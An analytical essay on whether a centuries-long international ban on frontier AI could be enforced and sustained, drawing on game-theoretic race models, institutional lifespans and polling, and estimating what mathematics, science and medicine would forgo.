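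Supporters of a ban most want to avoid controlling personal computers. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the 16-chip limit is equivalent to 48 to 160 PCs. If efficiency improved by 10% a year and governments tightened the limit to match, the limit would fall to a single present-day PC in 41 to 53 years. At 1% a year, that would take about four to five centuries. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Research restrictions are meant to keep the limit from having to fall that far. If they don't fully work, the ban would push governments towards the kind of surveillance its designers reject.

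### Weights and skills already in circulation

A treaty can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their training limit by mid-2025, many of them openly released, and accept that stopping people from using them isn't feasible. They would ban only substantial further training, which needs a lot of chips. Although most drives fail within decades, the files would survive if one collector in each generation copied them.

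This was acceptable in the draft because the models of 2025 didn't seem able to do much AI research. OpenAI's agents now complete a lot of research on their own, so that assumption is out of date. Scher notes that once AI can do most of the research, a secret project needs chips but hardly any human experts. Governments would then have to guard the weights of such models and check what people were using them for, perhaps by running automated filters over every conversation. They would have to do this on nearly every cluster that could run one, however small. So the longer governments wait to start a pause, the more intrusive it will have to be.

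Machine learning skills are widespread too. About 4.8 million people have taken one popular online course in the subject. Not all of them could train a frontier model, but they know the principles, which are also in textbooks. Fewer people can keep a training run on tens of thousands of chips from going wrong. Much of this skill is practical experience that nobody has written down, and it could disappear when the few hundred people who have it retire.

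Something like this has happened before. In the 1980s the United States made a secret material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who knew how to make the material had left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the records they had, but the material didn't come out right. They eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity in the ingredients, though the people who made Fogbank in the 1980s hadn't realised this.

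Fogbank shows that technical knowledge can disappear within a generation, even when a powerful government wants to keep it. But the engineers, who had money and knew the process was possible, recovered it within a few years, so forgetting is a poor substitute for a ban. Anyone trying to rebuild frontier AI after a century would also know it was possible, and would have far more published work to start from.

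Governments could try to speed up the loss of AI expertise by closing courses, restricting papers and finding AI researchers other careers. This might be worth trying under a permanent ban, but a pause would still need safety researchers. Each generation would therefore have to teach some of the dangerous knowledge to the next, and anyone who learned it could leak it.

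## Would governments keep to a ban for centuries?

Inspectors can enforce a ban only while governments want one. The usual objection is that governments won't want one for long, because each does better by racing to superintelligence, whatever its rival does. The table illustrates this argument with scores for two evenly matched countries. A country scores 1 if it builds superintelligence safely, 0 if its rival does, and −1 if either loses control of the system.

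| Your average score | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| You race | 0.57 | 0.28 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing scores higher in both columns, so both countries race and average 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if both paused.

### When self-interest favours a pause

The result changes if losing control is much worse than winning is good. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built the model behind these scores to find out how much worse it has to be. In the model, two countries each decide once whether to race or pause. A country that races gets there faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. A country that pauses and still wins has no such risk. Each country's expected score is:

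p[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p)[r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here p is the country's chance of building superintelligence first. The probability that its system is safe is s, which is 0.85 if the country races and 1 if it pauses. The probability that its rival's system is safe is r. W, between 0 and 1, is the winner's advantage over the loser. C is the harm from losing control, relative to the benefit of winning safely. The table above sets W and C at 1.

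The model also includes σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If σ is 0.1, a country that races while an evenly matched rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If σ is 0.2, the chance rises only to 68%, so a country has less to gain by cheating.

A country has no reason to break a shared pause if:

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L / 0.15 − 1

L is its chance of losing when both countries pause. With W at 1, σ at 0.1 and L at 0.5, the threshold is about 1.6. The next table gives the thresholds for evenly matched countries under the three combinations of W and σ that Roussel and colleagues plot.

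| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to keep a shared pause | C needed to pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If C lies between the two thresholds, each country wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Diplomacy could then make a difference. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious.

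When W is 1, a score of 0 represents losing to the rival, so C also depends on how bad a government thinks defeat would be. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a C of zero and will race, while one that considers defeat tolerable but extinction intolerable has a high C.

A pause is harder to maintain between unequal countries. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the leader would keep a shared pause at any C, but the laggard would keep it only if C were at least 3.6, because cheating is its best hope of catching up. At present this makes China harder to persuade than the United States, though their positions could easily reverse over several centuries.

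Roussel and colleagues think there is only limited room for a moratorium today, but that it is growing because experts, voters and governments have become more worried. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. They don't estimate C for any government, so we can't use the model to tell whether Washington or Beijing is above the threshold. The 15% figure is also a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk from racing were 50%, as Christiano believes, almost any C would sustain a shared pause. But C would have to reach about 73 before a country would pause alone, because in the model taking more risk increases speed.

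A more serious problem with applying the model to a centuries-long ban is that it assumes one country still wins when both pause. It treats a pause as a slow, perfectly safe route to superintelligence, with each country having an even chance of getting the prize. No leader who signed a 300-year ban would get anything. If leaders valued such a ban at 0.25 instead of 0.50, they would keep to it only if C were at least 3.6.

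### Many governments and fading memories

Governments would have to decide again every year whether to keep to the ban. Repetition usually helps people cooperate, because anyone who cheats can expect to be punished later. The threat of punishment would work if inspectors found a hidden data centre early, but it wouldn't deter a government that expected to win outright, because nobody could punish it afterwards.

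Roussel and colleagues model only one round, but they expect that in a longer game pausing would make sense until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead. So a pause could become harder to keep as it succeeded, because safety research would also make cheating much safer. If research reduced the risk from racing from 15% to 1%, the C needed to keep a shared pause would rise from 1.6 to 3.8.

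People might also forget why they wanted the ban, because a successful one would prevent the accidents that remind them. Suppose C starts at 3 and falls by 20% with each 25-year generation as people take the danger less seriously. After three generations it would be below 1.6 (3 × 0.8^3 ≈ 1.5), and both countries would have a reason to cheat. For the ban to last 12 generations, or 300 years, C could fall by only about 5% per generation (3 × 0.95^12 ≈ 1.6). A near miss might restore some of the fear, but nobody can count on having one that does no harm.

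Governments can also change their minds much faster than that. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made AI developers share safety test results with the government, as a sign of growing concern. President Trump revoked the order 15 months later, on his first day back in office.

Three hundred years is 75 American presidential terms. If each term had a 1% chance of producing a president who abandoned the ban, the ban would have a 47% chance of surviving all of them (0.99^75). Other countries could break it too. If nine countries could each do so independently, the ban would have an even chance of lasting 300 years if each country's chance of breaking it were about 0.026% a year, or one in 3,900.

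### How long institutions last

An international organisation would run the ban, and these cease to exist more often than many scholars have assumed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 (39%) no longer existed by 2015. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average. This average excludes the majority that still existed, so it isn't the life expectancy of an international organisation.

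Of the 24 founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015. If the 24 were founded an average of about 130 years earlier, each had roughly a 0.6% chance of ceasing to operate in any given year.

Organisations with members all over the world were much less likely to die than regional ones, which is encouraging for a global ban. But security organisations died more often than technical ones, and the gap was wider for deaths that left no successor. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's sample, 17 of the 19 technical organisations that existed on the eve of the First World War survived it, but neither of the two security organisations did. Inspectors of a ban would do technical work such as counting chips, but the great powers would surely treat the ban as a security matter.

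*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, reports that one in six withdrawals by a member state is followed by the organisation's death. It argues that a single departure rarely kills an organisation, because the remaining members adapt or band together. An AI ban could probably survive a single departure in most cases, but it would be unlikely to survive losing the United States or China.

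National constitutions rarely last for centuries. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789, of which 192 were still in force, and estimated that more than half of constitutions last less than 20 years. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada, which had lasted 43 years on average. Even at that average, a country would replace its constitution about six times in three centuries. The Local reported in 2014 (*Norway's constitution beats US rival*) that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100, though many of the others were adopted too recently to have done so.

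Elkins and colleagues argue that ambitious leaders are the main threat to a constitution, particularly during wars and other crises. Constitutions are more likely to last if the public has a say in drafting and approving them, and if they are reasonably easy to amend. A clear text also helps officials and citizens agree on what counts as a violation, so they can resist it together.

It would be hard to make an AI ban both clear and flexible. A fixed limit on training compute is easy to understand, but governments would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved. A procedure that makes the limit easy to lower may also make it easy to raise.

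Empires have lasted longest. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025), Ciliberti studied 168 empires over about five thousand years and found a mean lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210. Samuel Arbesman had earlier studied 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found a typical lifespan of about 220 years. In both samples, the lifespans fit a constant risk of collapse, which would mean that an old empire was as likely to fall in any given year as a young one. The averages depend on what counts as a single empire. In Ciliberti's data, Rome and Byzantium are one empire, but each Chinese dynasty is a separate one.

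The table applies the hazard formula to these figures.

| Basis for the yearly hazard | Hazard | Chance of lasting 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| What a ban needs for an even chance | 0.23% | 50% |
| 168 empires | 0.34% | 37% |
| 41 ancient empires | 0.45% | 26% |
| International organisations founded before 1900 | About 0.6% | 17% |
| A 1% hazard, for comparison | 1% | 5% |
| Constitutions at age 50 | 2% | 0.2% |

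A 300-year ban would need a lower hazard than any group in the table has. If two separate powers were each as durable as the average empire in Ciliberti's sample, there would be about a 13% chance that both lasted 300 years.

None of these institutions is a ban, though. A ban can outlive the states that made it if their successors take over the treaty, as Russia did with most Soviet commitments. It can also collapse within a month even if every government and constitution remains in place.

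### Does a ban get safer with age?

A constant hazard is an assumption, and the evidence on it is mixed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations' risk of ending is greatest in their first three decades, then falls and becomes fairly stable at around age 50. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) gives a similar pattern for constitutions, whose hazard peaks at about 2.7% a year at age 15 and falls to about 2% by age 50. Those rates look too low, because even at 2.7% a year half of all constitutions would last 25 years, and the same researchers estimate that half don't reach 20.

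States may follow the opposite pattern. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), a study led by Marten Scheffer, found that a state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off. The sample contained 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). This conflicts with Ciliberti's finding that the risk stays constant, but neither study supports the idea that states become steadily safer as they age.

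If the hazard of a ban fell over time, the ban could be much more likely to last. Suppose the hazard was 2% a year for the first 30 years and 0.1% a year after that. Over 300 years it would add up to 0.87 (30 × 0.02 + 270 × 0.001), which gives the ban a 42% chance of surviving (e^−0.87). Most of the danger would come in the first 30 years, while the people in charge still remembered why they had wanted the ban.

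A long record can also justify more confidence in a ban, even if the ban has not become stronger. Fragile bans tend to fail early, so one that has lasted a long time is more likely to be robust. If an observer starts by treating every hazard rate as equally likely, the chance that a ban which has lasted t years will last another T is t/(t + T). After 50 years, the chance of another 250 would be 17%. After 150 years, the chance of another 150 would be 50%.

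Religious rules are the best evidence that people can keep a prohibition for a very long time. Jews have avoided pork for more than two thousand years and Muslims for about fourteen hundred, through the fall of many states. Parents teach these rules to their children, and following them sets a community apart from its neighbours. A worldwide ban on AI couldn't do that, because it would apply to everyone. A religious rule also survives violations, since other people eating pork doesn't stop anyone from refusing it, whereas a single violation could be enough to defeat an AI ban.

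The Christian ban on lending at interest is a closer comparison, because breaking it was very profitable. The medieval Church threatened notorious lenders with excommunication, but merchants disguised interest as fees and currency exchange, and theologians gradually accepted more exceptions. By the nineteenth century, Catholics could lend at ordinary legal rates with little objection from their priests. The rule had formally lasted for many centuries while credit kept growing. An AI ban that eroded in the same way would become ineffective long before anyone repealed it.

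The religious rules we know best are the ones that lasted, and many other taboos disappeared along with the cults that observed them. Unlike a ban on pork, an AI ban would also face falling hardware costs and better algorithms, which would raise its chance of failing in any given year.

### Who supports a halt now?

American voters are worried about AI, but most haven't asked for a long halt. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that in a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

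Poll answers depend heavily on the options people are given. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for the pace of AI development. It found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

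Yet *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports much higher support for the Sanders and Casar plan, which pollsters asked about before the two published their bill. A person can approve of a halt when asked about it alone and still prefer a slowdown when that is also an option. People may also dislike superintelligence more than AI in general. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

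These opinions are a good base for regulation and perhaps for a short pause. They are weak evidence about a long pause, because people expressed them in a single autumn when they were worried about AI, and voters could think differently after 20 uneventful years.

President Trump opposes slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Trump's position may not hurt Republicans much politically, because 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well.

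China's government has shown interest in international rules but not in a halt. It signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including the United States, raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and adopted a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. It might still accept a halt if it believed the United States would keep to one, but it has little reason to believe that now.

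Companies have a lot of money at stake. The chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment, according to Roussel and colleagues. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of American AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but a slowdown lets them keep developing better products. A long freeze would let the leading companies keep selling today's models without the risk that a competitor would release a better one, so some might be comfortable with it, but their investors, who paid for future growth, would be much less happy.

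Commercial pressure to end a halt could weaken the longer it lasted. After 50 years, there would be no frontier laboratories with staff and shareholders to lobby for a restart, though armies would still have reasons to want one.

### Could governments restore a broken ban?

The 300-year figures treat the first collapse as final, but governments sometimes restore a rule after abandoning it. In the 1920s, Mexico relaxed its 1917 one-term limit for presidents so that a former president, Álvaro Obregón, could run again. He won in 1928, but an assassin killed him before he took office, and Mexico restored the full ban in 1933. Elkins and colleagues nevertheless give the limit as an example of a rule that has held. Similarly, 28% of the deaths of international organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data were replacements by a successor, as when the United Nations took over from the League of Nations.

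A lapse in an AI ban would be harmless if governments restored the ban before anyone built superintelligence. The yearly risk is therefore the chance of a lapse multiplied by the chance that someone builds superintelligence during it. If lapses began at a rate of 1% a year, there would be about three in 300 years. The world would have at least an even chance of avoiding superintelligence for that long only if the chance of someone building it during each lapse were no higher than about 23%. If that chance were 50%, the world's chance of avoiding it would fall to 22%.

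The danger of a lapse would depend mainly on how quickly someone could build superintelligence. If governments had dismantled the advanced chips and factories, they would probably have years to negotiate a new ban. If they had left large data centres running ordinary services, a company might need only months to build it. The compute overhang and algorithmic progress would both shorten this time, and both would tend to grow the longer the ban lasted. Governments would also have to find every new model and every hidden copy before they could be sure they had restored the ban.

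Even a ban that collapsed permanently might have served its purpose. If a ban had a constant 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would last a century on average, far longer than most supporters of a pause are asking for.

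## What would mathematics and science lose?

Mathematics is the easiest place to start estimating the losses from a pause, because the dates of its famous problems are known and a computer can check the answers. In the autumn of 2026, AI solved several problems that people had worked on for decades or longer.

### What AI proved between September and December

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an answer on 8 September. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that a smooth flow can break down, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing to get the 166-page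 proof, which builds on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same approach. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that they announced a stronger result on 20 November.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture. Under an assumption that nearly all experts accept, the conjecture implies that no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations for many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that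 lets a computer check every step.

The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem of all, followed on 20 November. It concerns prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, which can be divided evenly only by 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula predicts roughly how many lie below any given number. For a billion, it predicts 50,849,235, and the true count is about 1,700 lower, at 50,847,534. As MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture puts a tight limit on this error. It implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a billion is about 31,600.

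Alpöge and Claude found the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in about six weeks. In his account, he guided the search from a simplified setting towards the real problem, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He published only the Lean code because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, too long for anyone to read. Rubinstein ran four machine checks on the 17 million lines of code and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By 25 November, other Anthropic researchers and Claude had cut the code to about 76,000 lines.

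Anthropic and then OpenAI proved on 23 November that two classes of calculation, VP and VNP, are different. Whether they differ depends on two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. If the top row is a and b and the bottom row is c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 products, and the only difference is that half the products in the determinant have minus signs. Those minus signs allow a shortcut that lets a computer find the determinant in a few thousand steps. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the new proofs confirm this for any method built from additions and multiplications, by showing that the number of steps must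 grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

Anthropic's answer to the invariant subspace problem, released on 2 December, is only five pages long. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, says the problem is about a century old. The question is whether every well-behaved rule for moving the points of a certain infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller slice of that space within itself. An internal Claude model built a rule that doesn't. The proof passed three separate checking programs in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

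### How long would people have needed?

Nobody can say when people would have solved these problems without AI. One crude rule is that a problem open for t years has an even chance of staying open for another t years. Under the same rule, the chance that it stays open for T more years is t/(t + T), the formula also used in the estimate for old bans.

| Problem | Open since | Median further wait | Chance of staying open another 300 years |
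|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 167 years | 36% |
| Navier-Stokes | 1934 | 92 years | 23% |
| Invariant subspace problem | 1930s | About 90 years | 23% |
| VP versus VNP | 1979 | 47 years | 14% |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | 24 years | 7% |

The last column adds up to about 1.03, so the rule predicts that people working without AI would have solved about four of the five within 300 years.

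The rule assumes that a problem has the same chance of being solved every year, and that we know nothing about that chance except how long the problem has gone unsolved. It can be badly wrong about a particular problem. In 1990, when Fermat's Last Theorem was about 353 years old, the rule would have given a median of another 353 years until a proof, but Andrew Wiles finished one in 1994.

It also counts a year in the 1860s, when there were few mathematicians, the same as a year now. Suppose their number grew by 3% a year from 1859 to 2026 and then stayed level. In the next 33 years, they would do as much work as in that whole period ((1 − e^(−0.03 × 167))/0.03 ≈ 33). Under a rule based on effort instead of time, the median wait for the Riemann hypothesis would therefore be 33 years.

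People may already have been close to an answer. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) a draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that attempts to prove a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis. Vakil had hoped to give Masullo a year to polish it first. The draft had taken about 12 years and ran to 940 pages, according to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026). Within about eight hours, mathematicians using AI had reported problems, and the part that should reach the final conclusion is still a placeholder. If Masullo can repair the draft, AI may have brought the answer forward by only a few years.

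Experts hadn't expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon. In August, Claude made progress on a related question, and the mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that he saw no path from any of the approaches involved to a proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a solution in the 2040s as late as July, and in 2035 just before it came. They could take future AI into account, so they would presumably have expected people working alone to take even longer. The best guess seems to be that people alone would have needed several decades, though anything from a few years to a few centuries is possible.

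### What a freeze would keep

If a freeze began now, mathematicians would keep all of these proofs, which are already public, and the released models, which can still find new results. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song recently used GPT-6.2 Astra to find a faster way to compute the shortest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the AI had generated the main ideas and they had then checked and simplified the argument.

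The effect of a pause is harder to predict for unreleased models. OpenAI's October manuscripts and Anthropic's five-page paper both came from models that the public can't use. A law that halted development might let the companies release these models or might order them to lock them away, and the choice would matter to mathematicians.

A freeze would certainly forgo the work of stronger models. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, roughly 9%, which left more than 3,600. Today's models may solve some of these with more computing or better guidance, but others probably need a better model.

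The biggest open problem in computer science is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Mowshowitz reports that traders in a prediction market raised the chance of an answer before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% within a week, which he considers an overreaction. The question dates from 1971, so the crude rule gives people working without AI a median wait of 55 years and a 15% chance of still having no answer after 300 years. If stronger AI would have answered it by 2028, a freeze might delay the answer by about half a century.

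If the law allowed only specialised AI, mathematicians might keep programs built to prove theorems but lose general-purpose models. However, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that methods that work in mathematics should generalise to anything people can test reliably, including improving AI. An exemption for mathematics could therefore weaken the pause considerably. A ban on all thinking machines might also cover proof checkers. Reading the original Riemann code at ten seconds a line, for 2,000 hours a year, would take one person about 24 years.

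### Theorems and understanding

Many mathematicians would object to counting solved problems at all. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

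Terence Tao, one of the medallists, had spoken about this at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, reports that Tao described "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Tao has also explained why an answer can come too early. Pure mathematicians mostly set problems because trying to solve them develops the field, and they seldom need the answer itself. If AI solves a problem first, especially by a process nobody can inspect, mathematics as a whole may be worse off.

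Tao's explanation appears in Matt Baker's blog post *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. Baker agrees that the main point of mathematics is to improve human understanding, but he already finds AI extremely useful for that. He would be thrilled with the new tools "if we could just freeze this moment in time". When he wrote this in September, he didn't think anyone could, but a freeze on frontier AI would come quite close.

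Halting development in December would do little to bring back what he and his colleagues are mourning, though. Baker quotes Josephine Yu, who fears that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation" by taking away the problems on which students learn. The models that do this are already on sale. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, said after the October release that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field of research.

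The practical value of the new theorems is small so far. Aaronson knows of no direct use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly, but the theoretical gain is so tiny that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. He does think mathematicians could do many new things, some of practical value, if they understood the ideas in all 372 results. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central to mathematics, unless people are happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well. But he rejects the view that companies should leave open problems to people. He thinks this would protect mathematicians' careers without any demonstrated benefit to the public.

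How much people learn from an answer also depends on what they expected. Mathematicians had long proved theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, so confirming it changes less than refuting it would have. Other results were surprising. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a certain kind of outside help would let a quantum computer efficiently carry out any operation on its data. Most experts expected that it would not, but OpenAI's model proved that it would.

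A pause might help with understanding at first because mathematicians could catch up. The United States has about 8,000 academic research mathematicians (Braverman, 2026, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*). If each of the 372 October results took ten people two years to digest, the whole set would take 7,440 person-years, or less than one year of that community's time. Most of these mathematicians have other work, and few could follow any particular proof. Still, the backlog is a reason to pause for some years at most, not for centuries.

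Stronger AI might also explain proofs better. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that OpenAI's paper was impossible to read without AI help. She got an existing model to state some of the main claims clearly by combining pieces from all over the paper. Rubinstein is using several AI tools to write a readable guide to the Riemann proof. Two days after the announcement, the guide had reached 265 pages, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. If better models would write better explanations, a pause would deprive mathematicians of those as well as of new theorems.

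The medallists' argument is therefore strong against a race to solve famous problems, but much weaker as a case for a long halt. During a halt, people would come to understand more of the mathematics they already had, but they would miss what they could have learned from better tools and undiscovered theorems. Nobody can quantify that trade-off. Philosophers who have recently tried to define mathematical understanding disagree, according to Boston Review, and Braverman argues that a theorem's importance comes from the value people assign to it.

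### How fast would science advance without stronger AI?

In the early years of a pause, the other sciences would probably lose less than mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory, while physicists have to build detectors and drug developers have to run trials. Over centuries, the loss depends more on how well science would do without stronger AI.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) compared the pace of progress with the number of researchers. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the growth produced by a given amount of research halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. Doing that for 300 years would take about 23 doublings, or nearly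 nine million times as many researchers.

The number of researchers may well fall instead. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s, and most people already live in countries where women have too few children to keep the population stable. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones modeled a population that never stops shrinking. In his model, fewer people produce fewer ideas, and living standards level off instead of continuing to rise. A decline of 1% a year would reduce 8.2 billion people to about 410 million in 300 years.

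A simple version of Jones's model combines the two problems:

growth rate of A = g × N × A^(−β)

A is productivity, which depends on the stock of ideas, and N is the number of researchers. Both start at 1. g is today's growth rate, which the table sets at 2% a year. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, ideas wouldn't get harder to find, but the American data suggest it is about 3.

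| Assumption | Productivity after 300 years | The same progress at today's pace | Time needed for a century's worth of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 2% | 403 times today's | 300 years | 100 years |
| Researchers decline 1% a year, ideas get no harder | 6.7 times | 95 years | People never quite get there |
| Researchers stay level, ideas get harder | 2.7 times | 49 years | About 6,700 years |
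| Researchers decline 1% a year, ideas get harder | 1.9 times | 32 years | People never get there |

Suppose superintelligence would make a century's worth of progress in its first ten years. If growth stayed at 2%, people would make the same progress in 100 years without it, so a 300-year pause would delay those discoveries by about 90 years. If ideas kept getting harder to find and the number of researchers stayed level, people wouldn't make all of those discoveries before the pause ended. If the population shrank, they might never make them all, however long the pause lasted.

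These figures are more precise than the evidence justifies. Bloom and colleagues had less than a century of data on the whole economy, and productivity is a poor measure of scientific knowledge. Research may also have become less productive partly because of paperwork and badly chosen projects, which a society could fix in 300 years.

AI would also make slower progress as ideas became harder to find. With β at 3, a century of progress in ten years would take about 670 times today's research effort. Huge numbers of AI researchers might supply that effort, but experiments would still take time. Jones mentions automating research as a possible way to keep living standards rising while the population falls, and a long pause would largely rule that out.

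People could speed up science in other ways during a pause. If today's AI tools permanently doubled the effective number of researchers, 300 years of research would bring 60 years' worth of progress at today's pace instead of 49, assuming new ideas keep getting harder to find. Recruiting more people could do more, since only about one person in a thousand now works as a researcher. Ten times as many researchers would bring about 87 years' worth of progress.

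## What would medicine lose?

Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If that is right, medicine would lose the most from a pause. Amodei has personal reasons for caring about this. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself started out as a biologist. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research.

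### Why Amodei expects fast cures

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He stressed that, beyond analysing data, it would work as a "virtual biologist", choosing experiments and telling laboratory robots or human assistants how to run them. He guessed that such AI could make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

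He bases this on how biology has advanced so far. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress, and most of these discoveries are tools, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make them, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria contain CRISPR, but took 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many AIs could work on different ones at once.

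Amodei doesn't expect 100 years of progress in a single year, because cells take time to grow and animal experiments can take months. Biological data is often poor, and living things are so complicated that it is hard to change one part predictably. Laws and habits also slow progress. He thinks AI would find ways around some of these limits, but only gradually.

If all goes well, he expects AI to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, reduce cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's and most genetic diseases, and cure most mental illness. He also thinks it could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that these are guesses and that many details will prove wrong.

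The argument leaves out the time it takes to turn a discovery into a treatment. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could use CRISPR to cut DNA wherever they chose, but regulators didn't approve the first treatment based on it until late 2023. A cleverer researcher might have saved the 25 years before the discovery, but it is less clear how much of the next 11 years anyone could have saved.

### From target to patient

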